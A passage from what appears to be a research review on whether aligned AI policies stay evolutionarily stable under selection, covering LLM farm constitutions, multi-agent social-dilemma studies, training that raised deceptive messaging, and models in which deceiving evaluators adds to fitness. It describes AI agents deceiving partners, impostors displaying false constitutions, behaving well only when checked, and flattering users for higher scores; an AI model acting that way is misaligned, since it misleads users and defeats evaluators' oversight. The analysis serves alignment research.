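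The benefit of enforcement over plain altruism looks well supported, but the extra benefit of the recursive rule is less certain. With Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of enforcer differ by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. Chassang had earlier run each constitution with a third model, gpt-5-mini, once under each of two rewriting procedures. Norm enforcers did better than ordinary enforcers (30.2 against 22.1 percent) when a rewrite could land on an empty slot in the constitution, and slightly worse (26.0 against 28.5 percent) when it could land only on an existing principle. With only one run of each, these differences could easily be due to chance.

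The gpt-5-mini farms seldom became purely selfish all at once. According to Chassang, their commitments to humans weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about growth and seed yields. Many late constitutions still mentioned people or kept a partial sharing rule.

### The finite-population explanation

Chassang explains the collapse with the theory of small populations and recurring mutation. The model is now a Moran process with only two policies, norm enforcers and selfish farms, and one farm is replaced at a time. When k of the N farms are selfish, the ratio of an enforcer's fitness to a selfish farm's is (1 − s)(N − k)/k. Putting this ratio into the earlier formula for fixation, or complete takeover, gives

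chance that one selfish farm takes over from enforcers = 1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹

chance that one enforcer takes over from selfish farms = ((1 − s)/(2 − s))ᴺ⁻¹

The second chance is the first multiplied by (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, this factor is roughly the share of time the population spends as enforcers. With s at one half and 100 farms, it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. Norm enforcement therefore passes the invasion test but is not stochastically stable. This is because selfish farms need only a third of the population to take over, while enforcers need two thirds.

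The direction of this result doesn't seem to depend on mutations being rare. In *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) show that the comparison of payoff totals used earlier for risk dominance, with a small correction for population size, determines which policy is more common at any mutation rate. This holds for a wide class of processes in which a population changes by one member at a time. The selfish policy has the higher total, 1 compared with 0.5 for the norm enforcer.

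### Why the explanation is too slow

The formulas predict that selfish farms will take over eventually, but the experiment lasted only 100 rounds. With s at one half and N at 100, the chance that a single selfish farm takes over is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The simulation replaces about 25 principles per round. Even if every replacement created a fully selfish farm with its own independent chance of taking over, a takeover would happen about once in 10¹⁶ rounds. Replacing 40 farms at a time instead of one changes the exact figure, but is very unlikely to bring it anywhere near 100 rounds.

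The calculation assumes mutations are so rare that each one either spreads or dies out before the next arrives. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows that this approximation is safe for games like this one, where the best reply to each policy is that same policy, if the mutation rate is below 1/(N ln N). With N = 100 farms, that is about 0.2 percent. In the experiment, a quarter of the farms lose a principle every round, and all of them also go through a revision. Many altered farms are therefore present at once, so they don't each have to start alone.

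A rough calculation suggests that rewriting alone, without selection, could reduce the share of beer humans receive to about the level observed late in the run. Suppose each rewrite is equally likely to hit any of the ten slots in a constitution, so that a given principle has a 2.5 percent chance of being erased per round. Half of the original sharing principles would be gone after 27 rounds. If farms returned 50 percent of their beer until they lost the principle and nothing afterwards, humans would receive 6.6 percent in round 80 and 4.0 percent in round 100, with an average of about 18 percent over the whole run. The observed late figure of about 6 percent is within that range. Over the whole run, humans received less than 18 percent on average from altruists, as expected if selection also favoured selfish farms, and more than 18 percent from both kinds of enforcer.

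Selection can counteract rewriting only up to a certain rate. In a large population of norm enforcers where 40 percent of farms are replaced each round, the outcome depends on what fixed fraction of enforcers turn selfish each round, assuming none turn back. If 2.5 percent turn selfish each round, selfish farms level off at about 7 percent of the population. Above about 4.3 percent, the enforcer population collapses. At 7.5 percent, selfish farms are in the majority by round 12.

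The chance of losing the sharing principle is 2.5 percent, and the chance of losing any of the norm enforcer's three principles about sharing and trade is 7.5 percent. Both rates are plausible readings of the design. A farm that loses one of these principles doesn't always become selfish, but the full revision every round can do further damage. So frequent rewriting is a more likely cause of the collapse than a rare run of bad luck. Repeating the experiment with the same rewriting but handing out new farms at random would test this, because any remaining decline could not come from selection.

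### Which way rewriting pushes

In the formulas, Chassang assumes that enforcers turn selfish as often as selfish farms turn into enforcers. Chassang calls this probably optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it. Some recovery is possible because the model's training data covered charity and business ethics, so the model could reintroduce sharing.

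Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, list reasons why mutation rates might differ between states. For example, players who are doing well have less cause to experiment, and errors are more likely in complex situations. Both effects could make norm enforcers mutate more often, because they give up half their growth and have complicated rules to interpret. The revision prompt may also add a bias. It includes how much beer the farm sent to humans and how much it invested, but the only result it reports from that choice is the number of new farms won. The model could therefore revise its principles to favor growth even if farms did not compete.

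How much this bias matters depends on how common mutations are. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in a two-policy game unless selection is infinitely strong. But their condition depends directly on population size and only logarithmically on the ratio of the two mutation rates. In Chassang's rare-mutation model with 100 farms, selfish farms would have to turn into enforcers about 6 × 10²⁹ times as often as the reverse to offset the difference in fixation chances, which no realistic revision procedure could achieve. When rewriting is frequent, however, cutting harmful rewrites from 7.5 to 2.5 percent per round is enough to preserve the norm.

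The outcome also depends on which strategies can mutate into which. García and Traulsen simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies, each described by three yes-or-no choices. Tit-for-tat did much worse when a mutation could change only one choice than when any strategy could turn into any other, and unconditional defection overtook it under much weaker selection. Constitutions also tend to change one principle at a time. Chassang's three-policy model allows for this by letting enforcers turn into altruists far more often than they turn selfish directly, and norm enforcement does badly there too.

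Stated values can survive repeated rewriting. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models and remained through repeated revision, even in a GPT-4o run with more than 100 versions, where about 30 percent of the distinct words in each prompt were new.

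Several differences could explain the contrast with the farms. Stroganov's models weren't competing, nothing erased their principles at random, and they could stop revising at any time, whereas Chassang's farms have to revise in every round. Training had probably already given the models their core values, but it is unlikely to have given the farms a rule about returning half one's beer. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, while Chassang measured how much beer people received. Still, Stroganov's results suggest that the rate of harmful rewriting depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72 percent of its own drafts and stopped by choice in every run, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o discarded under 4 percent and stopped in only one of nine runs.

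### An enforcer that adapts to the population

Norm enforcers do badly when outnumbered because they still share and still refuse most trades. Chassang's alternative, the pragmatic norm enforcer, shares and refuses trades only when its own kind is common. When its kind is rarer than a first threshold, it trades with everyone and shares nothing, as a selfish farm does. Above that threshold, it trades only with its own kind. Above a second threshold, it also starts to share, and its contribution rises until it reaches the full amount at a third threshold.

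If the first threshold is at least one half and the second is at least 1/(2 − s) (two thirds when s is one half), a pragmatic farm never invests less than a selfish one, whatever the mix. A selfish farm is then no more likely to take over a pragmatic population than a pragmatic farm is to take over a selfish one. Chassang concludes that with only these two policies and very rare mutations, the population spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic.

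That bound is cautious. For 100 farms, a full share of one half, and the thresholds of 50, 85 and 95 percent from a numerical example by Chassang, the formulas give these chances.

| | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish farm takes over from enforcers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| One enforcer takes over from selfish farms | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second row. Pragmatic farms are at no disadvantage when rare, so their numbers can drift upward until enforcement becomes advantageous.

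However, the pragmatic policy can persist without helping anyone. If 7.5 percent of enforcers again turn selfish each round and none turn back, pragmatic farms in a large population would level off at about 74 percent. That is below the 85 percent at which they start to share, so people would receive nothing.

The version in the experiment is less extreme. Its constitution tells farms to return at least 50 percent when their partner is committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise. Each farm also learns the average share humans received in the previous round. If this share is above 40 percent, the farm applies all its trading restrictions, but if it is below, the farm asks only that its partner return something.

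With gpt-6-luna, humans received 33.0 percent of the beer on average, or 4,334 units over the run, more than under any other constitution. Their share again declined over time. With Qwen3-8B, they received 34.4 percent on average, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. That is 7.3 percentage points more than they received under the norm enforcers, or about two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

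In the gpt-5-mini runs, this constitution caused periodic trade conflicts. When the average rose and farms became stricter, many productive trades failed, and the flow of beer to humans fluctuated. In one pair of runs, pragmatic farms made 15 percent less beer than norm enforcers, though humans received 31 percent more. In the Qwen3-8B runs, pragmatic farms made slightly more beer than norm enforcers.

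It isn't clear that refusing trades is what helped. With Qwen3-8B, 86 percent of trades succeeded among farms that started as altruists and 84 percent among those that started as norm enforcers, so enforcement blocked few extra trades on average. A simpler explanation is repetition. The altruist constitution mentions returning beer to humans in one principle, both ordinary enforcer constitutions in two, and the pragmatic constitution in three. A commitment written in several places is harder to erase by overwriting one slot, and it reminds the model of the goal at every revision. A control group of altruists with the commitment written three times and no trading rules would help separate the two explanations.

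### Constitutions that partners can't see

The stability proof assumes that farms can recognise a weaker constitution when they meet one. Suppose a variant shows its partners the full norm-enforcer constitution but keeps all its beer. It trades with everyone and invests 1 per meeting, while real enforcers invest 1 − s, so it spreads from any starting share. This is worse than the secret handshake from the theory section, which helped a variant only when it met its own kind.

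Enforcement can work even if enforcers miss some impostors. If they detect and refuse an impostor in a fraction d of meetings, a rare impostor invests 1 − d on average, which is less than 1 − s whenever d is greater than s. Farms that give away half their beer must therefore catch impostors more than half the time, and farms that give away a tenth must catch them more than a tenth of the time. The threshold is higher if enforcers also wrongly refuse each other. If they do so in 10 percent of meetings, the farms that give away half must catch more than 55 percent of impostors.

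Chassang acknowledges that an agent may not apply its published constitution to every important decision, and that checking whether it does might expose a firm's trade secrets. As a first step, Chassang suggests requiring agents to publish their broad principles, and notes that people judge each other's morality without direct access to each other's thoughts. Outsiders could compare these principles with an agent's record. But an agent could behave well whenever it expects a check, which was also a problem with staged collusion offers.

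### Variants outside the proof

The proof covers every combination of a fixed set of switches, and every alternative to the norm enforcer is weaker in at least one of them. Principles written in English allow far more variation. The experiment's starting text already contains one gap, because norm enforcers are supposed to return 50 percent but accept partners who commit to 40 percent. A variant that promises and returns 40 percent passes every check and invests 60 percent of its beer instead of 50 percent. At the experiment's turnover rate, it could grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 60 rounds. Humans would still get 40 percent, so this gap can't account for the fall to 6 percent, but it means the proof doesn't apply even to the constitution the farms started with.

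Other designs restrict what can change. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code and prompts, but its constitution has five core principles that cannot be deleted or demoted. Several models review the changes it makes to itself. Protecting the farms' sharing principle in this way would stop random overwriting. But a farm whose owner left the protection out would keep its advantage, so other farms would still need to detect and refuse it.

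Another option is to change what selection rewards. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a language model to search for constitutions that make a whole simulated society more stable. A constitution gains nothing just by helping its own agents expand at the expense of others. But someone has to control which constitutions get copied, and Chassang's farms have no one in that role. The farms can discipline each other only while production stays decentralised, because a producer large enough to grow its own barley and hops wouldn't need anyone's approval to trade.

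## Controlled experiment: competition between language-model variants

In Chassang's farming economy, a language model kept rewriting the constitutions, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from competition. Other experiments keep the competing variants fixed, so which ones spread depends mainly on how well they do against rivals. This is closer to the setting in which an ESS is defined.

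### Users who copy successful assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants play three social dilemmas, games where each player can gain at the group's expense. In the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit, and the group shares twice the total contributed. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half contribute. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

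Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for a Collective attitude (prompted with words like "altruistic") and 512 for a Selfish one ("opportunistic"). Each user's assistant has a setup, made up of a model and an attitude. In each generation, every assistant plays four games in random groups of 4 or 64, so its payoff depends on which setups it meets. Each user then compares payoffs with another random user and may copy that user's setup. A user who does so draws a new strategy from those written for that setup instead of copying the other user's exact strategy. The model and the attitude also each have a 0.25 percent chance of mutating.

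This table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, each 2,000 generations long. Welfare is the users' total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible (0) to the best possible (100).

| Game | Group size | Most common setup | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 11% | 4 |
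| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 9% | 23 |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 56% | 91 |
| Common pool | 64 | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 19% | 15 |

A Selfish assistant does what its own user asked, but in large groups nearly everyone ends up with one and nearly everyone is worse off. The harmful behaviour had the higher fitness in those groups. When Willis and colleagues made users more sensitive to payoff gaps, the Collective share in groups of 64 fell to between 3 and 6 percent. But group size also changes the temptation not to contribute. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only 3 percent in a group of 64.

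Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective setups survive in small groups because some groups happen to be all Collective and earn more than others. If this gave Collective setups higher fitness overall, stronger selection should increase their share. In the public goods game, stronger selection cut their share from 40 to 18 percent, so weak selection probably explains part of their survival. In the common-pool game, stronger selection left 87 percent of users with a Selfish Gemini assistant, yet welfare rose slightly, to 94. Gemini's Selfish strategies evidently limit their use of the pool enough to keep welfare high in small groups, so we can't tell from a prompt's label alone whether the resulting behaviour harms anyone.

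### Whether the settled states resist invaders

According to Willis and colleagues, the population never settles on one setup but fluctuates around an attractor, a mixture towards which selection tends to push it. They didn't fill a population with one setup and then introduce a few copies of another, so they did not measure an invasion barrier. Mutation did keep introducing invaders, with about 2.6 changes per generation across the 512 users. GPT's Selfish strategies still held 80 percent of the collective-risk population, which suggests they can persist under recurring mutation. This is closer to stochastic stability than to an ESS.

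The presence of a minority of Collective users doesn't show that selection supports a mixture, because mutation alone would keep them at about 10 percent even if imitation removed 2 percent of them per generation. The small-group averages also combine runs with very different shares. Several of the common setups have a standard error of 2 percentage points over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs.

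*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a rare-invader test. In its version of the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone risks losing what they kept. Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of five commercial models together in every proportion and measured the payoffs. From these they calculated the chance that a model introduced by a single newcomer would take over a population running another model, assuming that agents imitate higher earners and that newcomers arrive one at a time.

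Whether a single Qwen3-235B agent does better than the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents depends on population size. Gemini almost always contributes exactly its fair share of 20 units. Qwen usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the group needs more. One Qwen agent in a group with five Geminis can therefore leave the group 2 units short. At a 90 percent risk of loss, Qwen then keeps 2.2 units on average and each Gemini keeps 2.0, so Qwen is ahead if those six agents are the whole population. In a population of 30 with random groups, the Geminis average about 17 units, well above Qwen's 2.2, because most of them are in groups without Qwen and keep 20 each.

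With six agents, selection favoured Qwen. At 90 percent risk, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models picked at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini at 50 and 90 percent risk but still favoured Qwen at 10 percent. The switch to Gemini happened at only seven or eight agents. The favoured model also changed under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models, so a takeover result for one set of rivals may not carry over to another.

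### Retaliation against a particular partner

Cooperation does better when agents meet in pairs and can respond to a partner's past moves. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) followed the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) and had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has one of these three attitudes and plays each match with a random strategy written for that attitude. The population of 12 agents evolves by a Moran process, in which offspring inherit their parent's attitude.

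The runs started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each remaining attitude, so they didn't test rare invaders. But the published payoffs can be used to check whether cooperation is evolutionarily stable against aggression. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt style, cooperative agents earn more from each other than an aggressive agent earns from them, so rare aggressors can't spread. In nine of the 12, cooperative agents can also invade an aggressive population.

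One exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt describes the game as a real-world scenario. Its payoffs are as follows.

| | Against cooperative | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative earns | 2.574 | 0.985 |
| Aggressive earns | 1.796 | 1.290 |

Cooperation and aggression are both evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) here if no other attitudes are present. Cooperation's payoff is 0.778 higher than aggression's in meetings with cooperators and 0.305 lower in meetings with aggressors, which gives cooperation an invasion barrier of 72 percent. When aggressive agents started with eight of the 12 places (67 percent, below that barrier), they took over in 65 percent of runs.

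A cooperative attitude that resists aggression can still be replaced by a neutral one through drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6's neutral strategies cooperate almost perfectly with cooperative ones, and when the two attitudes started with equal shares of the population, each took over in 49 percent of runs.

Mistakes also weaken its protection. When each action had a 10 percent chance of flipping, aggressive takeovers became more common in all 12 combinations. For Claude's default prompt, they rose from 2 to 24 percent. When eight agents start out aggressive, chance alone would give them 67 percent of takeovers. With mistakes, they got between 52 and 77 percent, so selection did little to stop them.

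*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared pairs and groups directly. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B were given a benevolent, neutral or deceptive persona and could exchange messages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rare deceiver among benevolent agents earned 1.63 per round, while the benevolent agents earned 1.90 from each other. Under replicator dynamics based on the measured payoffs, the deceivers died out. An all-benevolent population was stable in only 70 percent of the resampled payoff tables, mainly because neutral agents earned nearly as much (1.84).

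In the group game, agents either harvest apples or clean up waste so that apples keep growing. A lone deceiver earned 7.13 per round, while its three benevolent partners earned 1.38 each. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested. Groups without a deceiver earned about 2.1 per agent, so deceivers would probably spread in a large population too, unlike Qwen in the collective-risk game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured these payoffs with fixed personas and didn't simulate selection in the group game. They attribute the difference to exclusion, since an agent can stop cooperating with one cheating partner but can't stop a cheat from harvesting the apples.

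Retaliation doesn't always remove deceivers from the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied replicator dynamics to agents that write programs to play for them and found stable states for both the cooperative and the deceptive type.

### Training one model to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In the better-performing version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Changes accumulated in each model's weights rather than through selection among fixed variants, and during training each message competed with another from the same model.

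This table shows the results of that version. Deception means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
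| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. The abstract gives relative increases, which sound larger, such as 188.6 percent for Qwen on social media. For sales and elections, it also pairs one model or training method's gain in success with another's rise in deception. The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

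El and Zou did not simulate a population or test a rare invader, but we can calculate the outcome from their contest results. Each contest has one winner, so two copies of the same model would each win half the time. In sales, a rare trained Llama model would win 55.9 percent of its contests, while the untrained models around it would win about 50 percent. Once trained models were common, a remaining untrained model would win only 44.1 percent. The untrained model therefore has no invasion barrier. If sellers copied models in proportion to their wins, the trained model would grow from 1 percent to half the market in about 40 rounds. Once every seller had switched, each would again win half the time, but with slightly more deceptive pitches.

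It doesn't follow that deception itself had the higher fitness. Only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches were deceptive. Even if all of those pitches had won, they would account for at most 1.3 points of its 5.9-point advantage. The rest came from something else, perhaps better writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. An honest variant might have won just as often, but El and Zou leave training against deception to future work.

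A repeat of the experiment used an audience described by demographic data instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and on social media it rose in only one of four cases.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but its experiment doesn't test for one. Two agents bid for a contract, GPT-4o picked the winner, and an agent then rewrote its own instructions once. In a setting that allowed deception, this raised one Qwen model's win rate from 12 to 56 percent, and its bids became more deceptive. The experiment had no population and didn't test whether an honest bidder could invade a deceptive one. From the start, the models made false claims in at least 84 percent of single-round bids, even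 when their instructions didn't mention deception.

### Harmful traits that spread as side effects

A harmful trait can spread even when selection rewards something else. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts and had them solve arithmetic problems. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of one of the most profitable agents' prompts. The agents competed but did not play a game against each other, because payoffs followed a fixed rule that didn't depend on what rivals did.

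In one market, agents received the same fee for right and wrong answers but paid for every token of output. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less made more mistakes. In eight of ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that the farming experiment lacked, with the same rewriting but random replacement. Accuracy in this control rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with only ten runs this could be chance. Rewriting therefore can't explain the collapse in the market that charged for tokens. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so they couldn't have been deliberately giving wrong answers to save money.

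## Models and simulations: selection by an imperfect test score

In the arithmetic market, an agent's income didn't depend on what its rivals did. Developers often select AI systems similarly, by scoring each candidate on a set of tests and building on the best one. The mathematics of stability is much simpler in this case. It is harder to determine how well the score reflects what a system does for people.

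### From stability to top score

Suppose each policy X has a fitness score f(X) that doesn't depend on the rest of the population. Then u(A,A) and u(A,B) both equal f(A), while u(B,A) and u(B,B) both equal f(B). The first ESS condition, u(A,A) > u(B,A), becomes f(A) > f(B). If f(A) = f(B), the tie-break requires u(A,B) > u(B,B), which also reduces to f(A) > f(B) and so fails. A is therefore an ESS exactly when it scores strictly higher than every other policy.

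This guarantee is stronger than usual in one respect, because the top scorer earns more at every population share and would recover even if B made up 90 percent of the population. But if A scores 80 and a misaligned variant that flatters its users scores 81, the variant likewise spreads from any starting share. If the variant also scores 80, it is a neutral invader and its share can drift upward. Proving that A is an ESS adds nothing to knowing that A has the top score, and the proof protects people only as far as the score measures what is good for them.

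The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows how far that is. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population that reproduces in rounds. For any trait z,

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f + average change in z during copying

If copying is perfect and z is the score itself, the change is the variance of the scores divided by their average, so the average score never falls. If z is a policy's value to people, the average value rises or falls depending on whether score and value are positively or negatively correlated among the variants currently present. Suppose half the population are honest assistants with a score of 80 and a value of 10, and half are flatterers with a score of 90 and a value of 4. One round of selection raises the average score from 85 to 85.3 and lowers the average value from 7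 to 6.8. The last term covers changes during copying, such as biased rewriting of constitutions, which can reduce value even if the score measures value perfectly.

### Programs that design their successors

Mutations in biology are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI system could design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in a tree that starts from a single program. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors, and no branch returns to an earlier program. Humans don't choose the successors, but they control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

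In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which all its descendants together multiply per generation, rather than on its own fitness. The exponent is the geometric mean over time of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. For example, suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, while another's is always 2.2. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but it only quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2 and the second lineage eventually takes over. An ESS test based on current scores would miss this because it covers only the next generation.

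Fitness does not always rise over time in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program has only one possible successor, which is less fit than its parent. Selection has no variation to act on, so fitness can fall to zero.

Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level under two conditions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, called η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. For any fitness level a just below the maximum, locked copies with fitness above a multiply by more than a in each generation. All other programs together multiply by at most a, because any unlocked program fitter than a loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked copies above a therefore take over,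 however close a is to the maximum. Under a weaker condition, where each program has probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth still has a floor, but average fitness can keep fluctuating.

A developer could approximate locking by archiving every model and continuing to run unmodified copies. This preserves every program equally, including any that score higher than an aligned policy, so it doesn't protect that policy from being replaced. If a locked variant starts as one program in a million and has 1 percent higher fitness than the locked aligned program, it becomes the more common of the two after about 1,400 generations. The aligned policy lasts only if no program in the reachable tree has higher fitness, and nobody can list the programs in that tree in advance.

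Harris also gives a theorem about the programs' value to people, which can differ among programs with the same fitness. If the average value at each fitness level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, the population's expected value converges to the average at maximum fitness. A test that tracks value well among ordinary models could therefore still lead to a bad outcome if it fails among the highest scorers. The theorem doesn't cover cases where one program could do unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs could outweigh everything else.

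### When deceiving evaluators adds to fitness

Harris next models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Harris assumes that any level of one can occur with any level of the other, and that successors inherit the two independently. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable levels. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the most capable honest program has a fitness of 10, but the population's fitness ends up near 12.

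The result depends on the independence assumption. The top scorer would be honest if each unit of fitness gained through deception reduced capability by more than one unit, or if evaluators caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness on average. The result therefore shows that selecting for capability won't remove deception if deception raises fitness overall, but it doesn't show that deception does raise fitness.

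Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, although Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the task. Qualities such as honesty or good advice would also be difficult to score without human judgement. The model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between lineages, so it doesn't cover policies that depend on how others respond, such as norm enforcement.

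### Survival of the flattest

A policy with the highest score can still lose if its altered copies do badly. Suppose P scores 10 and Q scores 8, but copying ruins 40 percent of P's successors and only 10 percent of Q's. If the ruined copies leave no successors, P's line multiplies by 6 per round and Q's by 7.2. Q takes over, even though P passes the ESS test on scores. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a low, broad peak of fitness beats a high, narrow one. Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed the prediction.

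Harris also gives a formula for the effect. Suppose d numbers describe a policy, and its fitness falls away from a peak of height f_max in a bell curve of width s. Copying adds a random change of typical size σ to each number. The population around the peak then multiplies in the long run by

λ = f_max · [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

With ten adjustable numbers and copying errors a tenth of the peak's width, a peak of height 1 has a growth factor of 0.61. With copying errors of the same size, a peak of height 0.8 that is five times as wide has a growth factor of 0.72, so it wins. With 100 numbers, the growth factors are 0.007 for the narrow peak and 0.29 for the wide one. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, although its fitness probably depends strongly on only some combinations of them.

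Harris doesn't think this formula suits AI systems that design their successors, because it assumes random, unbiased changes. It may better describe small, accidental changes during retraining. In that case, an aligned policy that still works well after such changes could outlast a fragile misaligned rival with a higher score. But this effect protects only traits that the score measures. If a small change makes a policy misaligned without changing its score, the altered copy survives as easily as an unaltered one.

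### Beliefs with a test signal and a true value

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models each AI system as a collection of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which is its effect on the world, and a signal, which is its effect on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. When signal and value both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ between them, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

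1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25 percent with no correlation, 17 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and 10 percent at 0.8. It reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect.

In the simulations, models with better test results leave more successors, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction. When test results and true value were uncorrelated, the average deceptive share rose from the expected 25 percent to 35 percent. A rise makes sense because selection removes beliefs with negative signals, none of which count as deceptive. If selection removed all of those beliefs and kept the rest in proportion, the deceptive share would double, reaching 20 percent even at a correlation of 0.8.

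Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters both have an average signal of 0.7, but the average value is 0.7 for the benign cluster and −0.7 for the deceptive one. The neutral cluster has an average signal of 0.2 and an average value of 0.1. The final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8% when the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the initial mix, and 55.3% when it made up 50%.

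The rise from 0.1 to 0.318 probably overstates the effect of selection. The first figure includes only the deceptive cluster, while the second includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. The neutral cluster's averages are close to zero, so it probably contains some such beliefs, which the first figure omits. The test gives the benign and deceptive clusters the same average signal, so selection should do little to favour one over the other, and both grow at the expense of the neutral cluster.

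When Eicher allowed mutations, models scored much higher. Under the strongest selection, average fitness reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But the average true value was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058).

The last simulations tried ways to reduce deception. Two of them changed how the test works:

- An improving evaluator, which gradually raises the correlation between signal and value, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points when used alone. Test scores also fell, by 0.101.
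- A changing test, with new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, lowered average true value by 0.060 when used alone.

Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150. When Eicher combined all three, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and average true value rose by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same. The Price equation suggests that the combination could work because mutation supplies new variation and a better evaluator makes scores correlate with true value, so that selection on the score also raises true value.

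Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. But the simulations didn't test the measures in pairs, so mutation and an improving evaluator might do as well without the changing test. Eicher also suggests that lower scores under an improving evaluator are a real drawback, but this is unclear because the signals that make up the score have changed.

### A judge who compares two models

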